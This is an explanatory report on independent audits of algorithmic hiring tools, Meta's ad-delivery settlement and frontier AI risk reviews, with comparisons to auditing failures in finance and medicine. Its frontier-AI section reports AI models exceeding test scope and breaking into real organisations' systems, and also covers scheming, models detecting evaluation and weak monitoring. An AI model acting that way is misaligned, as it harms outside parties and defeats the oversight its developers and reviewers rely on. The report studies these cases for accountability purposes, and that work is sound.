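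Those numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no report may be ignoring the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and co-authors call this ambiguity "null compliance". In the audits they collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That may partly reflect who chose to publish, since an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

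New York City's consumer agency, which enforces Local Law 144, did little to detect non-compliance. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the agency in December 2025. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the agency had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the agency handled complaints.

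Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The promised changes concern enforcement, and auditors' duties seem unchanged. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), from August, still describes an annual audit for race and sex bias, with fines starting at $500. For a large employer, a first fine that size costs much less than an audit.

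### What the New York audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from 31 employers and vendors. The city kept no central list, and some companies replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

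In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Chance will produce a few low ratios even without bias, because one audit may compare a dozen or more groups, some of them tiny. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. The law defines the ratio so that it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, usually because the auditor had left the group with the highest selection rate out of the comparison.

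Missing data are a more serious problem. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Suppose the tool in the first example also assessed 100 people whose group nobody knew. If they all belonged to group B and the tool rejected every one, B's selection rate would be 42 out of 300, or 14%, and its impact ratio would be 0.47. If it selected them all, B's rate would be 47%, well above A's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar limits for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that this result rests on an extreme assumption. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

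Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports did. In some of these, the auditor had produced the scores with a random-number generator instead of using data from real applicants. Random scores don't systematically favor any group, so the tool did well.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of HireVue's software that seemed to include the same results. Applicants couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the company they were applying to. If each employer sets its own cut-off score, a pooled ratio may poorly reflect outcomes at any one of them.

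### Two audits arranged with vendors

Two hiring-software companies arranged audits before New York required them. pymetrics, which compared applicants' results on short computer games with those of a client's successful employees, chose researchers at Northeastern University as its auditor. HireVue, which scores recorded video interviews, chose Cathy O'Neil's consultancy, ORCAA.

| | pymetrics | HireVue |
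|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the software apply the four-fifths rule as the company claims? | What fairness concerns do the people affected have about one type of assessment? |
| Access | Source code, documents and data | Mainly documents and interviews |
| Payment | About $104,000 from pymetrics to the university | A fee from HireVue |
| Publication | The researchers could publish good or bad results, after a check for confidential material | HireVue released the report, with restrictions on readers' use of it |
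| Result | The software passed | No major failure, but several matters to investigate |

The Northeastern team checked that pymetrics had implemented its test for adverse impact correctly and that the software didn't use race or sex when scoring applicants. They also examined whether a careless or dishonest employee could get around the safeguards. These are useful checks that would have been hard to do with only black-box access. But the team didn't test whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at a job. Satisfying the four-fifths rule doesn't show this, because a tool that picked people at random would also satisfy it, given enough applicants.

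*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) reports the findings and presents the audit as independent, but four of its eight authors worked for pymetrics, including the company's chief executive. The researchers had protected their right to publish, so there is no reason to think pymetrics dictated the result. Still, critics reasonably objected that a company could take a narrow technical pass, reported in a paper its own staff had helped write, and advertise it as showing that the product was fair.

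In January 2021, after an audit by ORCAA, HireVue announced that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. The audit covered only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who read the report, objected that this excluded the products that had drawn the most criticism, such as those that analysed faces. ORCAA had also recommended that HireVue look into how the software treated accents and very short answers, but the announcement gave little indication of this.

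ORCAA's approach could raise problems that a code check would miss, since an applicant may know that the software mishears a particular accent. It couldn't show how often this happened or how much it lowered scores. The main failure, though, was that the publication terms kept ORCAA from publishing its own summary on the same day as HireVue's, so the public couldn't compare the two.

### Meta's housing advertisements

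Meta's outside review was subject to court oversight. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued the company, alleging that its advertising system discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing advertisements. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty available at the time according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It also gave up a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System.

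The system works inside Meta's advertising auctions. Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids on their behalf. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score:

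total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

An advertiser may want to reach men and women equally, but if Meta predicts that women are more likely to click, the advertisement will win more auctions for women's attention. The new system regularly measures who has seen each housing advertisement and changes the bids to correct any imbalance. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but the system receives only noisy totals for each group, not individual users' race or sex.

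The settlement compares the people who saw an advertisement with those who could have seen it. The second group, the eligible audience, consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta counts impressions, meaning each time it displays an advertisement, and calculates

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

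If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. Shares of the eligible audience give more weight to people who see more advertisements.

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set targets for coverage, which is the share of housing advertisements whose variance is within a given limit. The targets rose in three stages during 2023 and then stayed the same. The table gives the first and last targets and the results Meta reported for May to August 2024.

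| Advertisements counted | Group measure | Variance limit | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
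| | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta had to send a compliance report to the government and an independent reviewer every four months. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, but the government had to agree. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the judge would have picked the reviewer if the two sides couldn't agree on one. Candidates had to disclose any other work for either side in the past five years.

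Guidehouse had much stronger terms than most AI examiners get. It could ask for any information it considered necessary to verify the targets. If Meta refused, they had to negotiate, and the judge had the final say. Meta could label information confidential, but Guidehouse could still pass it to the government. Guidehouse sent its verdict to the government and Meta at the same time, so Meta couldn't hide a failure. If Meta missed its targets, it had to explain why and say what it would do about it. After two failures in a row, the parties could begin a formal dispute and eventually ask the judge for a remedy.

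Guidehouse verified that Meta had met every target. The closest results came in late 2023, when race coverage was 81.3% against a target of 80.1%. In its fifth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse also examined weak points in the method, such as audience samples that were too small and users whose race Meta couldn't estimate. When it counted all the affected advertisements as failures, the lowest race result fell from 64.0% to 63.7%, still above the 56.8% target.

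But the exact match is unsurprising, because Guidehouse used Meta's own totals. It had no records of individual users or impressions, so it tested the earlier steps of the calculation on invented data. It could confirm that Meta's method worked and that Meta had added up its figures correctly, but it could do little to check whether the figures were true. The settlement's promise of access was less useful than it looks, because it covered only what Guidehouse needed to verify the agreed targets.

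The targets had flaws that even a perfect reviewer would have had to accept. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta can meet them by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same few men instead of reaching more men. It can also show the advertisement less to better-served groups until they match the worst-served group. If an advertisement gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, and the eligible audience is evenly split, removing 200 of the women's impressions brings the variance to zero without benefiting any man.

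Each advertisement also counts equally toward the targets, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet a 91.7% target while leaving the 83 largest of every 1,000 advertisements uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's coverage figures wouldn't have revealed it.

Imana and colleagues then tested the system as ordinary advertisers, buying pairs of identical advertisements with the system switched on for only one of each pair. The system reduced variance but reached fewer people for the same money, so advertisers were paying for Meta's compliance. When the researchers instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with Meta's system. Fairness therefore didn't require the extra cost, which came from the way Meta had built its system. Guidehouse received no information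 on costs.

The settlement scheduled oversight to end on June 27, 2026. The copy of the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, shows no filings after January 2023. Neither side seems to have asked the judge to settle a dispute between those dates. The threat of going to court may have been enough to make Meta cooperate, or Guidehouse may never have asked for anything that Meta didn't want to give.

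### Auditing how a system was built

These audits all examined finished products. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes also examining how an organisation decides to build a system. The assessor interviews everyone from executives to the people the system affects, collects the data, code and documents, and then rates each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for the process and once for the outcome. The lowest of the four overall grades is for inadequate access. This is a good idea because a company that withholds its records gets a bad grade instead of a vague report.

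The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a large company's tool for tagging business documents, which had already been withdrawn. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool in order to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Its designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The other was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed seven people there, including one user of the tool who wanted to know how it affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

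A fairness audit based on impact ratios would have missed both problems. But the trials were small, and the researchers collected no data on how either system performed, so they tested only half of their method. They interviewed none of the people the systems affected. Most of the six outside experts they interviewed thought the approach was broadly sound, though one couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it. The research had funding from a centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such assessments.

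### What made some audits more informative

The public did not always learn more from audits with greater access. The Northeastern team could read pymetrics' source code, while Imana and colleagues had only the access available to any advertiser. But Imana and colleagues chose their own question and tested the system on real advertisements, and they discovered that Meta's remedy was raising costs. Answering the pymetrics questions still required access to the source code, since nobody can check the code for a hidden misuse of race by playing the company's games.

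Keeping the company from controlling an audit's scope and publication seems to have mattered more. Meta couldn't declare itself exempt or keep a bad result from the government, whereas New York's employers could declare themselves exempt and HireVue had a good deal of control over what was published. A fixed measure also helps, because it gives the company less room to choose a flattering one, but it does little good if the data can be random numbers, as they could in New York.

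Imana and colleagues suggest that official reviewers should run test advertisements too. Guidehouse could have done this without seeing any more of Meta's secrets, and the results would have given it some evidence that didn't come from Meta.

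## What do outside reviewers of the most advanced AI models do now?

Outside reviewers of frontier AI mostly test a model themselves or check its developer's argument that the model is safe. They rarely certify that a company has met a standard, partly because no agreed standard exists. In 2026 some reviewers published information that the companies hadn't, but readers had to take much of the evidence on trust.

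### Who examines frontier models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has written many of the most detailed public reviews. It tests how well AI agents handle long technical tasks and examines companies' internal evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", which roughly means AI agents operating inside a company without its knowledge or permission. METR also tests individual models before release, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a June progress report, METR (2026) distinguishes these tests from periodic assessments of whole companies, which can cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

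Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aim and hides this from its developers. Companies also use tests that outside partners build for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, all built by one partner. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet.

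Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute.

In 2026, the British AI Security Institute published an alarming result from a test of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a test of only 20 runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the problem at least once. The outsiders affected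 presumably hadn't agreed to the test. The institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests.

### Testing, checking an argument and certifying compliance

Suppose a company has a filter meant to stop its model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. An outside reviewer can test the model by trying to get dangerous answers past the filter. The reviewer can check the company's safety argument by looking for gaps in its reasons for thinking that the filter keeps the risk low. To certify compliance, the reviewer has to establish that the company did what a standard or its own policy requires, which includes keeping the filter switched on.

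Reviewers have reason to check whether a filter is actually on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. A reviewer who tested the public product throughout those eleven months and read a sound argument for the filters could still have missed the lapse.

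The industry's own account of outside review leaves compliance out. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a group of companies that develop frontier AI, published a report on third-party assessment that explicitly excludes regulatory compliance and broader auditing. It says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it, and it gives them three functions:

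- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun the most important tests, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. It might also ask whether a test measures the right thing, since a cybersecurity exercise may reward puzzle-solving more than real skill at attacking systems.
- **Robustness** means testing the model with methods the developer didn't use. The assessor might look for scheming or try to get round the safeguards as a malicious user would.
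- **Supplementation** means lending the company expertise that it lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might help to design a test for the company's internal use.

Confirmation covers both testing and checking arguments, and robustness is almost entirely testing. Supplementation is useful, but I wouldn't count it as independent review, because a specialist who helps a company design its test isn't judging the company's claims. A company shouldn't present that help as outside approval.

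### METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the clearest recent case of an outsider checking a safety argument. The 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period to 15 July. METR examined the section on misalignment, which mainly concerned Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Misalignment means a model having aims or habits that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, up from very low in February.

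Anthropic's argument has several layers:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should cause little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations could be harder to find, but the expected harm from it is low.
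5. If some of this is wrong, safeguards may still prevent a catastrophe. They include automated systems that read records of the models' work afterwards, reviews of code changes, and restricted environments for the models to work in.

Anthropic acknowledged several limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it realised.

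In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, on behalf of METR, Anthropic's argument that the risk from such misalignment was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good aims.

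The argument that a model is safe because it couldn't carry out a catastrophe weakens as the model improves, and Anthropic is working hard to improve its models. Good training or good monitoring, by contrast, might also protect against a more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer can agree with a conclusion but find the case for it poor, because the reviewer may have other reasons to believe the conclusion.

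METR had reached a similar split verdict in May. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed an earlier Anthropic argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, but METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. METR published its original verdict alongside an updated one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

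The October review was most useful on monitoring. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have known that it gave too favourable a view until METR disclosed this. But the public still can't see the examples, so it can't judge how much weaker the monitoring is or whether METR interpreted the examples correctly.

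In October METR had one document, but it had seen more in earlier reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers and let METR interview staff. For METR's March 2026 review of a similar report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR a draft of an internal review and five passages withheld from the public. A reviewer with only one document can find a bad inference but can't easily find out whether the safeguards work as described. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that document reviews show how a company designed its safeguards but not how they operate.

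Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed after the company's feedback. The review came out on 20 October, more than three months after the period it covered, which was too late to influence whether Anthropic used those models in July.

### More access, more redaction

METR published a much deeper assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters because models that help to build their successors could advance too fast for safety work to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied free tokens (access to its models), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

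| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the risk from misaligned models low? | How much is AI speeding up Anthropic's research? |
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | The internal report, about 15 staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, from 12 August to 29 October |
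| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could veto publication or redact anything | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether it mattered |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Effect on release | Too late to affect models in use by July | None directly, since it assessed the company's pace and not a new model |

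METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

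Anthropic let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Other reviewers should do the same, because the table lets readers see where the gaps are. Readers still can't check how METR got from the missing evidence to its conclusion, which matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

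METR's review had better terms on paper but lost most of its best evidence to redactions, probably because METR saw far more that a competitor would want. The other review had no redactions despite its worse terms. Readers can therefore tell little about how open a company has been from the number of redactions unless they also know how much the reviewer saw.

The deeper access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators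 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had, although it wasn't false.

In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time, a claim that would have been hard to support from the public report alone.

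Outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models might have reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, and had found three break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. METR deserves only indirect credit for the discovery, but Anthropic hadn't found the fourth break-in until it was preparing records for an outside reviewer.

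### What other industries have that frontier AI lacks

Brundage and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that even the best current assessments of frontier AI lack features that are standard in other industries. The FDA's programme for outside review of devices has faults, but its reviewers need accreditation, use shared technical standards, and send their recommendations to an agency that can keep a product off the market. By contrast, METR needed no accreditation to review Anthropic. It had no common standard for how much evidence is enough, and its finding that the evidence was inadequate didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything.

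Financial audits also differ in scope. A listed company's auditor returns every year and must form an opinion on the accounts as a whole, whereas METR's October review covered one section of one report. METR's pilot with four companies was closer to a regular audit because it applied one exercise to several competitors over the same month, but the companies had chosen to take part.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this criticism. It says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. It wants accreditation, shared methods and stable funding to develop over time. In the meantime, it describes a system in which the developer decides when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment should go. It doesn't propose giving assessors a right to publish.

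The larger disagreement is over access. The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights. That is reasonable for a narrow test, such as whether a model can explain how to make a particular toxin, but it works poorly for reviewing a safety argument because the reviewer often can't know what to ask for. METR changed its mind about Anthropic's monitoring because of examples that the public report left out. A company that applied the minimum rule strictly could have left those examples out of METR's copy too.

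### Can reviewers keep up?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

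In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko asked several specialists about the plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called it "extremely naive". He thought that allowing any right to redact conceded too much from the start. The November assessment partly supports his view, since Anthropic's redactions removed much of the evidence but not the main conclusions. Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also worried that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff would become too friendly with them.

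Chiodo's most practical objection was that an audit team needs an expert to match each role on the development team, or nobody can audit that role's work. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. By his staffing standard, METR's team of about two and a half people was tiny. It spent perhaps 1,100 hours over eleven weeks studying an entire company's research. The Frontier Model Forum says that people who know both AI and a field such as biosecurity are rare.

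Reviewers also have little time. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, an eleven-week assessment now spans about as much progress as five months did at the old rate. A reviewer can work faster, but then has less time to design new tests or question staff. Reviewing the company periodically instead of rushing to finish before each release seems better, but a periodic review may not be ready when someone has to decide whether to release a particular model.

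The tests are also becoming less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. One likely reason is that current agents can recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks, so harder tests take a long time to build and even longer to try on people for comparison.

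Models also behave differently depending on who seems to be using them. In August, researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious and reason at greater length when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot. Chiodo proposed sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that random samples don't help reviewers anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and a reviewer with enough staff would both sample ordinary behaviour and look for new problems.

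Some evaluators doubt that frontier AI is ready for certification. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy safety measures that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

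I find this persuasive for the risk of losing control of AI, but not for everything a frontier company does. A certifier can check whether a bioweapon filter was on without a mature science of misalignment. The most important evidence is also the hardest to publish. Cotra concedes that investigators will have to accept some redactions to protect intellectual property, and the data that would best show how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research might also help a rival speed up its own.

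## Why might a certifier go easy on the company it checks?

A certifier may go easy on a company because the company usually picks the certifier, pays its fee and decides whether to hire it again, so a bad report could lose the certifier future work. This pressure contributed to several well-documented failures in other industries, though in some of them the bigger problem was that the checker looked at too little or believed what the company told it.

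### A simple model of the incentive

Suppose an auditor who cares only about money discovers a serious fault in a client's system. If it hides the fault, there is some chance, *p*, that somebody exposes the false report, and the auditor then loses an amount *L* in damages, fines and lost business. If it reports the fault, it raises the chance of losing the client by *q*, and that client's future fees are worth *V*. The auditor therefore reports honestly when

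*p* × *L* > *q* × *V*.

Take some invented numbers. The client's future fees are worth $2 million and honesty adds 50% to the chance of losing them, so honesty costs $1 million on average. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor must stand to lose more than $20 million before honesty pays. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Loss needed for honesty to pay |
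|---|---|
| None | $20 million |
| Chance of exposure rises from 5% to 20% | $5 million |
| Added chance of losing the client falls from 50% to 10% | $4 million |
| Future fees rise from $2 million to $10 million | $100 million |

A small firm can't lose more than it has. If the auditor in the example is worth $3 million, a $20 million court award bankrupts it, but its owners lose only $3 million. The chance of exposure would have to rise above one in three to make this firm honest, because larger fines wouldn't increase what the owners stand to lose.

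That chance depends on the kind of fault. A plane crash leads to an investigation, but a job applicant rejected by biased software will probably never learn that the software was biased. On this model, fairness auditors have more reason to be lenient than their fees alone would give them.

The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and the threat of prison. It treats a firm as one person, although the employee who signs the report may have different interests from the firm's owners. It also assumes the auditor knows the truth, but an auditor who would rather not know can do a shallow check. This is safer than lying because it is harder to prove the auditor hid anything.

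Unlike bribery, commercial pressure needs no corrupt deal, because everyone already knows who pays the certifier's fee. Certificates can also mislead without any such pressure. A certifier can honestly answer a question too narrow to cover the fault, or a company can deceive an honest certifier that depends on it for information. Tougher penalties for lying would do little to prevent either problem.

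### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for Enron. The Congressional Research Service (2002) considered whether the consulting had compromised the audit to be an important question.

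An inquiry for Enron's board, known as the Powers report, found that Andersen had helped to structure the partnership deals it then audited, and had charged $5.7 million for the advice. According to CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the inquiry concluded that Andersen "did not fulfill its professional responsibilities". Andersen replied that the inquiry was trying to protect Enron's leaders by shifting the blame (CNN, 2002). The board had an obvious interest in shifting it, but other evidence also pointed to commercial pressure. When one of Andersen's accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took the expert off Enron's business.

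The model doesn't explain Andersen's leniency toward Enron well if it treats the firm as a single decision-maker. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in a year when the firm earned around $9 billion. If honesty had a 50% chance of losing the Enron account, and exposure meant losing all revenue, honesty would have been the better financial choice whenever the chance of exposure was above about 0.3%. But the partners who handled the account depended on Enron for much of their standing, and most of the people who would suffer from exposure did other work. Andersen went out of business, and 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*.

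In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors, but the companies still pay for their own audits.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for the grades, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' grades before and after the 1974 change. While only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave the same bonds higher grades than Standard & Poor's did. Once Standard & Poor's charged them too, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came in the bonds where the agency had the most to gain from leniency, those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. This is good evidence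 that who pays for a rating affects the rating.

Before 2008, the agencies also graded securities that banks made from home loans. A few banks brought much of the business, and a bank that disliked one agency's grade could go to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of those it had given the top grade in 2006.

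Besides pressure from the banks, the commission blamed faulty computer models, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. An agency paid by investors would still have made bad predictions with a faulty model, although it would have had less reason to keep using that model.

Congress responded in 2010 by creating a government office to examine the rating agencies and telling regulators to rely less on ratings. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle claims over its ratings, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both settlements came roughly a decade after the ratings, and issuers still usually pay for their own ratings.

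### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Several hundred thousand women received PIP implants. The German firm TÜV Rheinland was PIP's notified body, a private organisation that an EU state designates to assess products. The firm certified PIP's quality system and examined the design documents, which described the approved silicone.

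TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder later admitted that staff hid the evidence from the inspectors. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often.

This case fits the incentive model poorly, because TÜV Rheinland apparently didn't know about the fault. The main problems were that its checks were narrow and relied on the company's information. A German patient argued in court that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't buying enough approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to look at such records, test the devices or make surprise visits, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. This left a gap in the rules, because a company that hid the evidence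 well could avoid these checks. In 2021, however, a French appeal court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

EU rules now require a surprise inspection at least once every five years. A fairness auditor who accepts a company's own totals is much like an inspector who reads the design documents but doesn't check the silicone.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most government inspectors could, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and controls their careers.

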